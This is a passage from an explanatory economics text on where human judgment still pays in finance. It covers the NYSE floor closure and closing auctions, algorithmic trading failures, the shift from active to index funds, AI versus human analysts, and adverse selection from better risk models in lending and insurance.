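On March 23, 2020, the exchange closed its floor after two people there tested positive for the coronavirus. Electronic trading continued, unlike in any earlier closure. Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared New York stocks with similar Nasdaq stocks before and after the closure. Without the floor, spreads were wider and pricing errors, a measure of noise, were larger. Pricing errors rose by 2 to 6%, according to the University at Buffalo School of Management's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). A 2020 draft, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, reported the largest effects around the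 opening and closing auctions, when trading is most complex.

The floor reopened in two stages, which helped the researchers work out what people had been contributing. On May 26, about 80 floor brokers came back, a quarter of the usual number, while the designated market makers kept working remotely. Some market makers returned on June 17, but the exchange didn't let them accept spoken bids and offers, according to Mondo Visione's *NYSE Trading Floor Opens To Designated Market Makers* (2020). Brogaard and colleagues compared the two stages and concluded that talking in person passes on useful information that algorithms lack. For example, a broker might learn from a colleague that a large seller has almost finished, which the order book wouldn't show.

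This evidence is less certain because the floor closed during one of the most turbulent months in the stock market's history. Comparing New York with Nasdaq removes the effect of shocks that hit both equally, but Nasdaq has more technology companies, and the pandemic disrupted their supplies less. The two reopenings make the researchers' case stronger than it would be with the closure alone.

### What people on the floor still do

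In *The Need For Speed*, Vahey and Oppenheimer call the New York floor "essentially a prop for CNBC", the business news channel. That is roughly right for most of the trading day. Like the specialist before it, the designated market maker must keep trading orderly in its assigned stocks, but it does most of this with a program that posts quotes. The number of floor brokers has fallen from about 2,000 a few decades ago to a few hundred, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020).

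People matter more in the auctions that open and close the day. The closing auction matches buyers and sellers at a single price at 4 p.m. Investment funds use that price to value their holdings, and index funds, which copy a published list of stocks, try to trade at it. If customers want to buy 500,000 shares and sell only 300,000, someone has to find a price that attracts more sellers, or supply some of the missing shares. A program can usually do this, but the market maker can run the auction by hand if the imbalance is unusual.

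The exchange says this judgment improves prices. NYSE's *DMMs Return to the Floor (and to Auctions)* (2021) examined the auctions that restart trading after a sharp price move has halted it. After the market makers returned from about four weeks of remote work that winter, the auction prices were closer to the prices of the next two minutes. But the exchange earns money from its floor, and the weeks after the return had more trading and larger price swings than the weeks before it.

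Floor brokers also have a privilege in the closing auction. In the years that Hu and Murphy (2020) studied in *Vestigial Tails?*, most customers had to submit their orders by 3:50 p.m. at the latest. A customer who used a floor broker could enter, change or cancel a special order, called a D-Order, until ten seconds before the close. D-Orders made up about a third of the auction's volume, but the exchange left them out of its published estimates of the closing price until 3:55.

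Hu and Murphy found that these estimates were poor. In large companies' shares between 2011 and 2018, the New York estimate was off by more than 1% on average just before 3:55, compared with about 0.1% at Nasdaq, whose auction is fully electronic. When the floor closed in 2020, D-Orders disappeared and the New York estimates improved:

- At 3:55, orders already matched with each other made up 84% of the auction's final volume, up from 56%.
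- The average error in the estimated price fell by about 31%.

Both changes reversed when the brokers returned. The closing prices are harder to interpret. During the closure, the gap between the closing price and the last market price widened by about 4 basis points relative to Nasdaq, and only about half of that increase disappeared afterward. In the published version of *Vestigial Tails?*, the main evidence against the New York design is that price changes in its closing auctions are more likely to reverse than those at Nasdaq.

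This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that people improved trading in 2020. Brogaard and colleagues studied the floor as a whole, while Hu and Murphy studied a rule that let some customers act later and with better information than others. Brokers could use good judgment for their own customers and still make the auction less predictable for everyone else. The exchange could keep the brokers and publish their orders sooner.

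The brokers' part in the auction has meanwhile become more automated. In July 2021 the SEC approved a rule change that ended orders that brokers call out in person at the close (SEC, 2021). Lichoulas (2025) reports in *NYSE Closing Auction* that since August 29, 2025, brokers have entered D-Orders only through outside software that automates the task. The market makers, however, may gain some discretion. In March 2026 the exchange asked the SEC to let them set closing prices outside the current limits for exchange-traded products (funds that trade like shares).

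### Why the closure cost the exchange little business

If customers had valued the floor highly, many would probably have left the exchange when it closed. *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened* (2020), by SIFMA, the trade association for US securities firms, gives the NYSE's share of all US stock trading.

| Month in 2020 | New York Stock Exchange's share | All exchanges' share |
|---|---|---|
| January | 13.0% | 60.1% |
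| March | 12.3% | 63.4% |
| April | 10.8% | 58.4% |
| May | 10.4% | 58.1% |
| June | 11.0% | 58.1% |

The New York exchange lost about 2 percentage points of market share between March and May, but exchanges as a group lost more than 5 as trading by small investors boomed and more trading moved off exchanges. SIFMA concluded that the closure had some effect and that the June figure showed a recovery. The floor may have had little to do with that recovery, because the exchange's share reached 21.9% on June 19, and without that day the June average would have been about the same as May's.

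The exchange kept most of its business partly because computers were already handling about 80% of its volume and the market makers could run their programs from elsewhere. The closing auction for a New York-listed stock took place only in New York, so a fund that needed the official closing price had to trade there. Customers sent ordinary auction orders before 3:50 instead of D-Orders.

Many customers wanted the brokers back. On the day the floor reopened, D-Orders made up 19.1% of the closing auction, compared with the usual 32.9%, even though only a quarter of the brokers were there. Three days later, when index funds had to adjust their holdings, floor brokers traded more than 780 million shares in an auction worth nearly $60 billion, according to NYSE (2020).

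Options traders missed their floor for a different reason. McCrank (2020) reported in *Will US exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* that some customers of Cboe, a large options exchange, couldn't complete their riskiest and most complex orders by computer. Cboe planned to reopen its floor but was also developing software to do the same work.

Having a floor hasn't protected the exchange's share of trading since then. That share fell to 6.94% in October 2025, which Rosenblatt called a record low.

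### Failures at machine speed

Average spreads are poor evidence about rare disasters, which are a common reason for wanting people involved. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by about 9% before recovering most of the loss. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission investigated jointly that year and found that a fund company had started a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock index futures. The program set its pace by recent trading volume and ignored the price. Fast traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

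The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computer system stopped the fall in the futures market by automatically pausing trading for five seconds. The price began to recover when trading resumed. The pause was too short for people to work out what was happening, but it gave other buyers time to arrive.

Human judgment had mixed effects in the share market. Many trading firms had set their programs to stop after a large price move so that staff could assess the danger. Some of those firms then stayed out of the market, which was sensible for each of them but left few bids, and some shares of sound companies traded for a cent. The New York exchange's price limits switched many stocks to the slower auction on the floor, but a dozen other exchanges could still trade past its manual prices, so the pause couldn't slow the whole market.

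People were more useful afterward. Exchange officials and regulators canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their earlier level, and regulators later required trading pauses that apply to every exchange at once.

Knight Capital, one of the largest dealers in US shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, because of a software failure. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had copied new trading software to only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still ran old code, which no longer registered when an order was complete and so kept sending more orders. In response to 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second, too many for any staff of reviewers to approve one at a time.

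But people had time to prevent the loss before trading began. A second technician could have checked the installation, but Knight had no procedure requiring this. Before the market opened, its computers also sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error. The firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, staff made things worse when they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, because those servers then started sending unwanted orders too.

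Knight bore this loss itself, and investors had to rescue it within days. It had a strong financial reason to pay for a second technician, whose time would have cost almost nothing by comparison. The firm evidently misjudged the risk, and competition can punish such a mistake only after a firm has made it.

### Who receives the value of the floor

Knight would have kept the full benefit of better checking, but some of the benefit of the New York exchange's floor goes to traders elsewhere, because better prices help everyone who trades a company's shares. Hendershott and Moulton reached the same conclusions about Hybrid whether they used prices from New York alone or from all markets.

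Suppose floor traders save investors half a basis point on all trading in a stock, and investors trade $1 billion of it a day. The floor then saves investors $50,000 a day, and suppose it costs $20,000 a day to run for that stock. If only a tenth of the trading takes place in New York, the exchange must charge its own customers an extra 2 basis points, four times what they save, to recover the $20,000. A customer who trades elsewhere avoids the charge and still gets the better prices, as long as enough others stay. Every customer has the same reason to leave, so the exchange eventually gives up a floor that saved investors $30,000 a day more than it cost.

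The closing auction doesn't have this problem. Customers who want the official price have to trade where the exchange sets it, so the exchange can charge more for using a person. Hu and Murphy estimate that D-Orders brought in $52 million to $101 million in 2018. They also suggest that the brokers' privileges at the close may partly subsidize the market makers, who have to post narrow spreads the rest of the day.

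A human role can shrink even when it is worth more to the market than it costs, because the brokers who choose where to trade get the same benefit whether or not they help pay for it. The studies suggest that New York's floor traders provided some of this shared benefit, though not much per trade, and customers who cared about speed had little reason to wait for them.

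## Why investors left human stock pickers for index funds and quantitative funds

Savers and their advisers decided whether human fund managers got any business, as brokers and trading firms did for human dealers on the exchanges. A mutual fund pools many people's money and invests it for them. An active fund charges for a manager's judgment about which shares or bonds to own. An index fund buys everything on a published list, such as the S&P 500 list of large American companies, or a representative sample of it, so nobody at the fund has to decide whether a company is a good investment.

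Index funds first became available to American savers in the 1970s. Their share of the money in US stock, bond and mixed funds rose from 19% at the end of 2010 to 52% at the end of 2025, according to *US-Registered Investment Companies* (2026) from the Investment Company Institute, the funds' trade association. The institute's *Active and Index Investing, June 2026* gives the most recent totals.

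| Type of US fund | Active funds | Index funds | Index share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US shares | $8.6 trillion | $15.2 trillion | 64% |
| Foreign shares | $3.3 trillion | $3.4 trillion | 51% |
| Bonds | $5.1 trillion | $3.2 trillion | 38% |
| Mixed | $1.8 trillion | $0.1 trillion | 5% |
| All | $18.8 trillion | $21.9 trillion | 54% |

US stock index funds overtook actively managed US stock funds in August 2019, with $4.27 trillion in assets against $4.25 trillion, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Passive Overtakes Active in US Stock-Fund Assets* (2019).

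### Sharpe's arithmetic

The best-known argument for index funds needs almost no data. In *The Arithmetic of Active Management*, the economist William Sharpe (1991) divided the investors in a market into passive investors, who hold every stock in proportion to its total market value, and active investors, who hold any other mixture.

Suppose all the shares in a market are worth $100 billion and return 8% in a year, or $8 billion. Passive investors own $40 billion of them and earn $3.2 billion. The other $4.8 billion goes to the active investors, who own $60 billion, so they also earn 8% on average. One active investor can earn 12% only if other active investors earn less than 8%.

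Active and passive investors then pay their costs. In 2025 the average American stock mutual fund, weighted by size, charged 0.64% a year if it was active and 0.05% if it followed an index, according to the Investment Company Institute's *US Fund Expenses and Fees* (2026). From an 8% return, active investors would keep 7.36% and passive ones 7.95%, so active investors as a group must trail, however talented they are.

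Fund managers are only some of the active investors, though. Active stock funds held 11% of the value of US shares at the end of 2025, and index funds held 19%. Hedge funds, pension funds, individuals and others held the rest. Fund managers could therefore all beat the market without contradicting Sharpe's arithmetic, if they regularly won at the expense of amateurs.

Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, disputes the equality itself. The equality assumes that the market never changes, but companies issue and buy back shares and indexes add and drop companies, so even passive investors have to trade. Suppose active investors buy newly issued shares at $20 and sell them to index funds at $21 when the company joins the index. They gain a dollar a share at the passive investors' expense. Pedersen concludes that active managers as a group can be worth positive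 fees, though this doesn't settle whether they are worth the fees they charge.

### What one percentage point costs

Suppose two funds earn the same return before fees, but one charges a percentage point more. A saver puts $10,000 into each for 30 years.

| Yearly return after fees | Value after 30 years |
|---|---|
| 7% | $76,123 |
| 6% | $57,435 |

The extra point costs $18,688, or a quarter of the larger sum. It costs only about $100 in the first year, which is easy to overlook when share prices often move by 10% or more. In 2025, active funds charged an average of 0.59 percentage points more than index funds. That difference would cost a saver whose investments returned 7% before fees about 15% of the final sum.

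The fees also show how little an index fund spends on people. The average index stock fund has $15 billion and collects about $7.5 million a year in fees. The average active stock fund has less than a fifth as much but collects about $18 million, part of which pays for research.

### How often active managers win

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which licenses its indexes, regularly counts how many active funds fail to beat them. In 2025, 79% of active funds investing in large US companies trailed the S&P 500, the fourth-worst result in 25 years of counting, according to InvestmentNews' *Active managers stumble again in 2025 as large caps dominate* (2026). *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) puts the figure for the first half of 2026 at 67%. Over the 20 years to 2025, 95% of all active US stock funds trailed a broader index, according to Swedroe's *Active Management's Persistent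 Failure*.

Morningstar, a fund research company, compares active funds with real index funds after fees and counts a fund that closed as a failure. Its *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026) covers the ten years to June 2026.

| What the fund invests in | Active funds that survived and beat index funds |
|---|---|
| Large US companies | 13% |
| Medium-sized US companies | 25% |
| Small US companies | 29% |
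| Foreign and global shares | 27% |
| Real estate | 43% |
| Bonds | 45% |
| All categories | 25% |

A third of active funds in the cheapest fifth of their category succeeded, compared with 20% of those in the most expensive fifth.

Even before fees, 67% of the institutional accounts that managers invested in large US companies trailed the S&P 500 in 2025, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025*. This is consistent with Sharpe's arithmetic, which is about the average dollar, because most managers can trail while a few large ones beat the index. Large companies also rose much more than small ones that year, which hurt managers who had put some of the money into smaller firms.

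Active managers dispute the count. The Investment Adviser Association's *Active Management Performs Much Better Than SPIVA U.S. Scorecard States* (2026) summarizes a study by the finance professors Cremers, Fulkerson and Riley, which the managers' trade body sponsored. The professors gave large funds more weight, compared active funds with real index funds, and judged closed funds on the years before they closed. By this method, 43% of the money in active US stock funds beat index funds over the five years to 2024, whereas S&P had credited only 15% of the funds with outperforming. The method is reasonable, since most savers' money is in the larger funds. But 43% is still less than half, so for US shares the two sides mainly disagree about how badly active management did.

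Some managers are probably worth their fees, but a saver has to identify them in advance. Of the funds investing in medium-sized companies that ranked in the top quarter in 2021, none stayed there through the next four years, according to Advisor Perspectives' *S&P Persistence Scorecard Reveals Universal Struggles for Active Strategies* (2026). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a fund that ranked by luck alone would have a 1 in 256 chance of staying in the top quarter that long, and one with a 40% chance each year would still fail 97% of the time.

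Skill is hard to detect because returns are noisy. A skilled manager might beat the index by one point a year on average, but typically land about 5 points above or below that average in any single year. By the usual statistical standard, it would take about 100 years of results to distinguish this manager from a lucky one. Fees are known on the first day, so savers who can't tell which managers are good have reason to choose on price, even if good ones exist.

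### A slow change under mostly neutral law

No law made savers leave active funds, and active managers stayed free to compete for their money. Legal rules still had some influence. For example, funds must publish their fees, and American employees have sued employers for offering needlessly expensive funds in retirement plans.

A change in how financial advisers are paid probably mattered more. Versions of long-term mutual funds that charged neither a sales commission nor a yearly marketing fee rose from 46% of sales in 2000 to 92% in 2025. Many advisers now charge customers a percentage of their savings instead of taking a commission from the fund, so they lose nothing by recommending a cheap index fund.

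Index funds took about half a century to overtake active ones, while London's futures pit lost nearly all its Bund trading in under two years. A slow dealer soon notices losing money on particular trades, but an investor in an expensive fund loses a little to fees every year, often while still making money overall. Active fund managers also cut their fees to keep investors, and the average fee on their stock funds has fallen by about 40% from 1.06% in 2000.

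### Quantitative funds

An index fund does without the stock picker's judgment rather than automating it, and relies on the prices that other investors have set. The growth of index funds is therefore evidence that customers will stop paying for human judgment when they doubt its value, not that software is better than people at evaluating companies.

Quantitative managers are a closer comparison with AI because their models pick investments by rule. A simple model might rank companies by profit relative to share price, buy the top hundred and repeat this every month. A discretionary manager could look at the same figures and reject one of the companies because its chief executive seemed evasive.

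*Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) compared the two kinds of manager using data from 1996 to 2014 on more than 9,000 hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy and institutional investors. It classed a fund as quantitative if the fund's description contained words such as "algorithm", "computer" or "statistical", so some funds may be in the wrong group. It then took returns after fees and subtracted what investors could have earned from simple, well-known strategies. The table shows the remaining return, and its macro funds are those that bet on interest rates, currencies and whole markets.

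| Type of fund | Yearly return left over | Volatility | Return per point of volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro, discretionary | 1.6% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| Macro, quantitative | 4.9% | 10.9% | 0.45 |
| Shares, discretionary | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.25 |
| Shares, quantitative | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.34 |

Quantitative macro funds earned three times as much as those run by human managers, but their returns swung twice as widely. Harvey and colleagues consider the two approaches similar after adjusting for that volatility. All four had worked for or advised Man Group, which sells quantitative funds, so they had no obvious reason to favor the human managers.

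At the end of 2014, quantitative funds made up 31% of the hedge funds but held only 26% of the money. Harvey and colleagues say some large investors avoided quantitative funds altogether, and suspect those investors distrusted algorithms. So human managers held most of the money in this market without producing better results. Unlike the invented lender's applicants, hedge fund investors were apparently willing to pay for a human to make the decisions.

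The economist Simona Abis studied how US stock mutual funds performed from 2000 to 2017. According to the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, she found that quantitative funds did better outside recessions and funds run by human stock pickers did better during them. This fits the idea that people cope better than models with unfamiliar conditions, since a model has few recessions to learn from. But the United States had only two recessions in those years, so the finding is weak evidence for a general rule.

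### Human analysts, AI and both together

Investors can check stock analysts' forecasts against the later share price. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained an "AI analyst" on company accounts, industry and economic data, and the text of company disclosures to forecast share prices 12 months ahead. Their paper, *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, compares its forecasts with those that human analysts made from 2001 to 2018.

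The AI was closer than the analysts to the actual price in 54.5% of cases, according to the investment firm Alpha Architect's summary of the published version. The figure in the 2022 draft was 55.9%. In that draft, about two thirds of the AI's modest lead disappeared when the researchers corrected the analysts' predictable biases, which may come from their incentives as well as their psychology.

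People did better than the AI on small companies, companies close to financial distress, and those whose value lay in things like patents and brands. The AI did better when there was a lot of public information to read. This resembles mortgage lending, where underwriters kept the unusual files but not the ordinary ones.

The researchers then gave the AI the analysts' forecasts as an extra input. The combined model beat the AI alone in 54.8% of cases. It also avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the AI's. Extreme errors can be very expensive, so the reduction in the AI's extreme errors is a good argument for keeping people involved.

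But the analysts in this test made their own forecasts instead of reviewing the model's output, and the model set how much weight their forecasts received. The result is evidence for paying people for information the software lacks, not for paying them to approve its conclusions. A firm would also have to compare the improvement with the analysts' salaries.

The forecasts end in 2018, before large language models could read and summarize company reports. Today's software would presumably beat the analysts more often. It is less certain that analysts would still improve its forecasts, because some of what they knew then may have been in documents that the earlier software read badly.

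Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026), in *Mimicking Finance*, used AI to predict mutual fund managers' trades from their past behavior, and got the direction right 71% of the time. The model doesn't predict the size of a trade, according to investingLive's *Bloomberg* (2026). Managers of larger and more expensive funds were harder to predict, and those who had been in the job longer were easier to predict.

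A program that copied a manager would copy the bad trades too, so a high score doesn't mean the program would make more money than the manager. But it does suggest that a firm could very cheaply reproduce much of what a manager does. Managers would then have to justify their fees by the trades the program couldn't predict.

Language models can also do work that quantitative funds used to leave to people, such as interpreting a company's account of its own prospects. According to Alpha Architect, Fabozzi, Chin, Yelnik and Liew argued in 2025 that discretionary managers' advantage is therefore shifting to other parts of the job rather than disappearing. Returns won't settle the matter soon, because if a fund run by a language model beat its index in 2025 and 2026, investors would find it almost as hard to tell skill from luck as they do with a human manager.

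### Why some research stays profitable

Index funds depend on other investors' research. If every investor bought the whole index, nobody would sell shares in a badly run company or buy those of a promising one, and prices would stop reflecting the difference. Anyone who then did some research could make easy profits.

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that if prices already reflected everything research could discover, researchers couldn't recover their costs and would stop. Prices would then become less accurate until research became profitable again. Markets should therefore settle at a point where prices are wrong just often enough to pay for the work of correcting them.

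Suppose mispriced shares offer $60 million a year in profits, split equally among research teams that each cost $3 million a year. The market can support 20 teams. If ten of them quit, the other ten earn $6 million each, and new teams have reason to enter.

If a program can do the same research for $500,000, firms add programs until each human team or program earns $500,000. Each human team then loses $2.5 million a year and closes. Research continues, as it must under Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, but programs do all of it. Human teams would last only if they found mispriced shares that the programs missed, or if using the programs made them much cheaper.

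Sharpe's arithmetic also implies that skilled active investors gain mainly at the expense of less skilled ones, who have the most reason to move to index funds. As the less skilled leave, the remaining managers compete against stronger rivals to profit from smaller mistakes. Index funds could therefore grow much larger before human research became easily profitable again.

### Where discretionary managers still hold money

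Human managers still control a great deal of money. Active funds held $18.8 trillion in June 2026, more than the $9.9 trillion that all US long-term funds held in 2010. Quantitative funds hold some of that, but State Street Global Advisors' *Quantitative vs. Fundamental Equity Investing* describes them as a growing minority of active stock investing. Active bond funds took in $36 billion of new money in June 2026, while active stock funds lost about the same amount.

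Some of the largest hedge funds, including Millennium and Citadel, divide their money among many separate teams. Some teams use models and others rely on a manager's judgment. The firm limits how much each team can risk and takes money away from those that lose too much. Unlike savers, the firm sees every trade, so it doesn't have to judge a manager by a few yearly returns. The people on these teams choose investments, but the firm restricts them closely.

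Human judgment faces less competition in private markets. A private equity firm buys whole companies, and a private lender negotiates each loan. No index fund can cheaply buy a slice of every private company, because most of them aren't for sale on any given day. An investor who wants to own them usually has to pay someone to find them, agree a price and sometimes replace the management. Private funds also estimate the value of their holdings between sales, so customers can't easily compare them with an index, and managers face less pressure to cut fees.

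## How a weaker risk model attracts the worst borrowers and policyholders

An expensive investment fund that loses half its savers still collects its usual fee from the others. A lender or insurer also has to worry about which customers leave, because a rival that judges risk better can attract the safer ones. The lender or insurer can then lose money on those who stay, much as a slow dealer loses money on out-of-date quotes.

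Suppose half of a lender's applicants are safe and cost it an average of $2 in unpaid debt for every $100 it lends, while the other half are risky and cost $10. The lender can't tell them apart, so it charges everyone $6 on top of its other costs and breaks even. A rival then builds a model that can tell them apart and offers to charge the safe half $3 instead. They accept, and the rival makes $1 on every $100. The first lender keeps only the risky half, who pay $6 and cost $10, so it loses $4 on every $100.

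If the first lender raised its price to $10, it would break even, but it would keep only the risky borrowers, half its former business. If it charged everyone slightly less than $3, it would attract both safe and risky borrowers, at an average cost of $6, and lose more than $3 on every $100 lent. It can lend to safe borrowers at a profit only if it can recognize them. This is the reasoning behind the claim that lenders and insurers must match a rival's model.

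### How insurance customers sort themselves

A single price can break down even if no insurer has a model. In *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976) assumed that customers know their own chance of an accident and insurers don't, that any firm can enter the market, and that each customer buys only one policy.

Suppose an accident costs $10,000. Half of customers have a 2% chance of one each year, and the other half have a 10% chance. An insurer that sells full cover to everyone has to charge $600 to break even. A new insurer offers only $5,000 of cover, for $150. The table adds each premium to the average loss that customers would bear themselves.

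| Customer | Full cover | Half cover |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | $600 | $150 + $100 = $250 |
| High risk | $600 | $150 + $500 = $650 |

Low-risk customers switch unless they are extremely worried about the uncovered $5,000, and high-risk customers stay. The new insurer makes $50 on each policy, while the old insurer now pays out an average of $1,000 on each $600 policy. This happens even though the new insurer knows nothing about any customer except which policy they chose.

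The half-cover policy can't last either, because once the old insurer raises its price to $1,000, high-risk customers also want the $150 policy. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that if the market settles at all, high-risk customers buy full cover at a price that reflects their own risk, and low-risk customers buy so little cover that high-risk customers don't want the same policy. If every customer in the example has $20,000 and gets the same satisfaction from each doubling of wealth, the low-risk policy covers only about $2,300 of the $10,000 loss. Low-risk customers would pay $200 for full cover, but an insurer that offered it at that price would attract high-risk customers too.

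Rothschild and Stiglitz call this harm "completely dissipative" because low-risk customers lose and high-risk customers gain nothing. A model that identified low-risk customers would let them buy full cover without making anyone else worse off.

If there are few high-risk customers, the market may never settle, because some new policy can always upset the existing ones. This result depends on customers buying only one policy, an assumption that Rothschild and Stiglitz themselves called objectionable. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later let insurers and customers choose what to disclose about the policies they had sold and bought. In that version the market always settles, and a common price partly survives competition. Everyone buys some cover at that price, and high-risk customers buy the rest of theirs at a price that reflects their own risk.

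### The winner's curse among banks

Banks test their applicants, but the tests are sometimes wrong. Broecker (1990), in *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition*, studied banks whose tests are independent, so someone who fails one bank's test may pass another's. The more banks there are, the more applicants pass at least one test, and the less creditworthy the average borrower becomes. This is a form of the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the value of what was for sale.

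Shaffer (1997), in *The Winner's Curse in Banking*, describes a simple version in which people apply to one bank after another until one approves them or all have refused. A bank can't tell which applicants other banks have already refused. The table assumes that half of applicants are bad risks and that each bank's test is right 90% of the time.

| Number of banks | Good applicants who get a loan | Bad applicants who get a loan | Bad borrowers' share of loans |
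|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 99% | 19% | 16% |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 41% | 29% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 88% | 47% |

With 20 banks, the tests achieve little more than lending to everybody would, even though each test is as accurate as before.

Broecker also found that if all banks charge the same interest rate, any one bank can improve the quality of its borrowers by charging slightly less. Good applicants tend to pass several banks' tests and can take the cheapest offer, while bad ones often have to accept the only offer they get. A lower rate therefore attracts better borrowers as well as more of them, which strengthens the usual pressure to undercut.

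### What a rival's accuracy costs

The lender in the opening example faced a rival that never made mistakes. Suppose instead that the rival's model rates each applicant correctly with probability *a*, and that everyone it rates as safe gets an offer below $6 and leaves. Those customers cost the rival an average of

2*a* + 10(1 − *a*) = 10 − 8*a*

for every $100 it lends. The customers who stay with the first lender cost it 2 + 8*a*, so at a price of $6 it loses 8*a* − 4.

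| Rival's accuracy (*a*) | Lowest price the rival can afford to offer | First lender's loss per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | $6.00 | $0 |
| 60% | $5.20 | $0.80 |
| 75% | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| 90% | $2.80 | $3.20 |
| 100% | $2.00 | $4.00 |

A rival that is wrong about two applicants in five can still take business from a lender that charges everyone the same.

The first lender can protect itself only partly by getting a model of its own. Suppose it has one that is 80% accurate and makes different mistakes from the rival's. With no competition, the applicants it rates as safe would cost it $3.60 per $100. If the rival first takes everyone its own model rates as safe, the remaining applicants whom the first lender rates as safe cost more:

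- $4.18 if the rival's model is 60% accurate
- $6.00 if it is 80% accurate
- $7.54 if it is 90% accurate

A lender can therefore see its losses rise when neither its model nor the population of borrowers has changed.

Who benefits from a better model depends on who else has one. In the opening example, the rival charged safe borrowers $3, but they would otherwise have paid $6, so it could have charged $5.90 and kept most of the gain. If another lender then built an equally good model, the two would bid the price down toward $2. Hauswald and Marquez (2003), in *Information Technology and Financial Services Competition*, reached the same conclusion with a more general model. In their model, interest rates and bank profits rise when technology improves a bank's ability to process information, but interest rates and the return from screening applicants fall when technology gives banks easier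 access to information. They argue that this also holds for insurance and securities.

### What credit scoring did for a car lender

*The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) studied a company that made loans to car buyers with low incomes or poor credit records. The average loan was about $9,000, and interest rates were close to 30% a year. Until 2001, dealership staff asked applicants about their income, work and debts but didn't check their credit histories. Every buyer had to put down at least $600.

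In late June 2001, the company began using credit histories and a computer model to score applicants. In the first year, 50.3% of borrowers in the safest third repaid in full, compared with 30.5% of those in the riskiest third. Einav and colleagues found that profit per loan was roughly $1,000 higher for loans made in the year from July 2001 than for loans made in 2000.

| | Riskiest applicants | Safest applicants |
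|---|---|---|
| Main change | Minimum down payment rose to more than $1,000 | Larger loans for better cars |
| Share who bought a car | Fell by more than half, from almost a quarter | Hardly changed |
| Default rate | Fell from 70% to 62% | Hardly changed |
| Profit per loan | Rose by $1,205 | Rose by $1,059 |

This is a before-and-after comparison at one company, so something else could have contributed to the gains. But the economy weakened during the period, which should have made repayment worse, and the estimated gains grew when the researchers controlled for local unemployment and house prices.

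The study is strong evidence that scoring was profitable, but much weaker evidence that rivals forced the company to adopt it. Many of the company's executives traced the idea to the hiring of a senior colleague with a quantitative background, and customers had to visit a dealership and apply to learn what terms they qualified for. Some of the risky applicants who couldn't afford the new down payments presumably went to other lenders. If those lenders had no scores, they would have suffered the losses that the theory predicts, but the study has no data on those lenders.

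Scoring did not remove people from the process either. Sales staff still helped customers choose a car and discussed terms with them, though head office now set the minimum down payment. In the 2009 draft of Einav, Jenkins and Levin's *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, differences in profit between dealerships hardly narrowed, which suggested that local staff still mattered a great deal. The version published in 2013 concluded that the differences did narrow, and that scoring may have replaced some of what local staff knew.

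### Losses at new banks and in crowded markets

A new bank should suffer badly from the winner's curse, because everyone the existing banks have rejected can apply there. Shaffer tested this on 475,027 quarterly observations of American commercial banks from 1986 to 1995. New banks wrote off less than mature banks in their first year and about the same in their second. In years three to six they wrote off roughly twice as much, and their losses remained higher until about the tenth year.

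Inexperience could also explain this pattern, though Shaffer points out that regulators require new banks to hire experienced people for key positions. The low initial losses are less informative, since new loans have had little time to go bad.

Shaffer also compared almost 3,000 mature banks across American cities in 1990. Banks lost more on their loans in cities with more banks. Going from five banks to six was associated with extra losses equal to 0.027% of loans. The pattern appeared in business lending but not in consumer lending, where banks often used the same credit records. The results fit the theory, but the number of banks and the other factors Shaffer included explained less than 2% of the variation in losses.

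There is also some evidence that newer lenders take the better customers. *Fintech Lending and Credit Market Competition* cites a 2019 study by Cornaggia and colleagues that found online lenders took profitable borrowers from existing banks.

### When a human underwriter is the advantage

Under the theory, a lender is at a disadvantage if it knows less than its rivals, whether its knowledge comes from people or software. Suppose two lenders make $10,000 loans and use the same model, which is 80% accurate. Of every 100 applicants the model rates as safe, 20 are risky, so defaults cost an average of $360 a loan. One lender pays an underwriter $25 a file to talk to these applicants, and the underwriter turns down 5 of the 20 risky ones and none of the safe ones. That lender's average default cost on the remaining 95 loans falls to about $326.

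The underwriter costs about $26 for each loan the lender makes and saves $34, so the lender can charge slightly less than its rival, which relies on software alone. In this case, adverse selection leaves the rival with the five applicants the underwriter refused. If it charges them $360 each, it loses $640 on each loan.

By contrast, an underwriter who always agreed with the model would only make the loans $25 more expensive. Safe and risky customers would have the same reason to leave, so the lender would have a cost disadvantage but wouldn't attract the worst borrowers.

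Experiments show that people can add information, but not reliably. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, worked with 428 companies that sold goods to other businesses on credit. All received computer-generated risk scores and recommended credit limits. A random half also got an on-screen slider for adjusting these recommendations to reflect what they knew about a customer. Overall, the companies with the slider ended up with customers who paid better. But their advantage in credit risk came entirely from customers that were private firms with no public accounts or social media presence.

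Where several sellers competed hard for a customer, those with the slider did worse than the others on credit risk but won more future orders. Costello and colleagues suggest that people were willing to accept more risk to make sales, a goal that wasn't part of the model.

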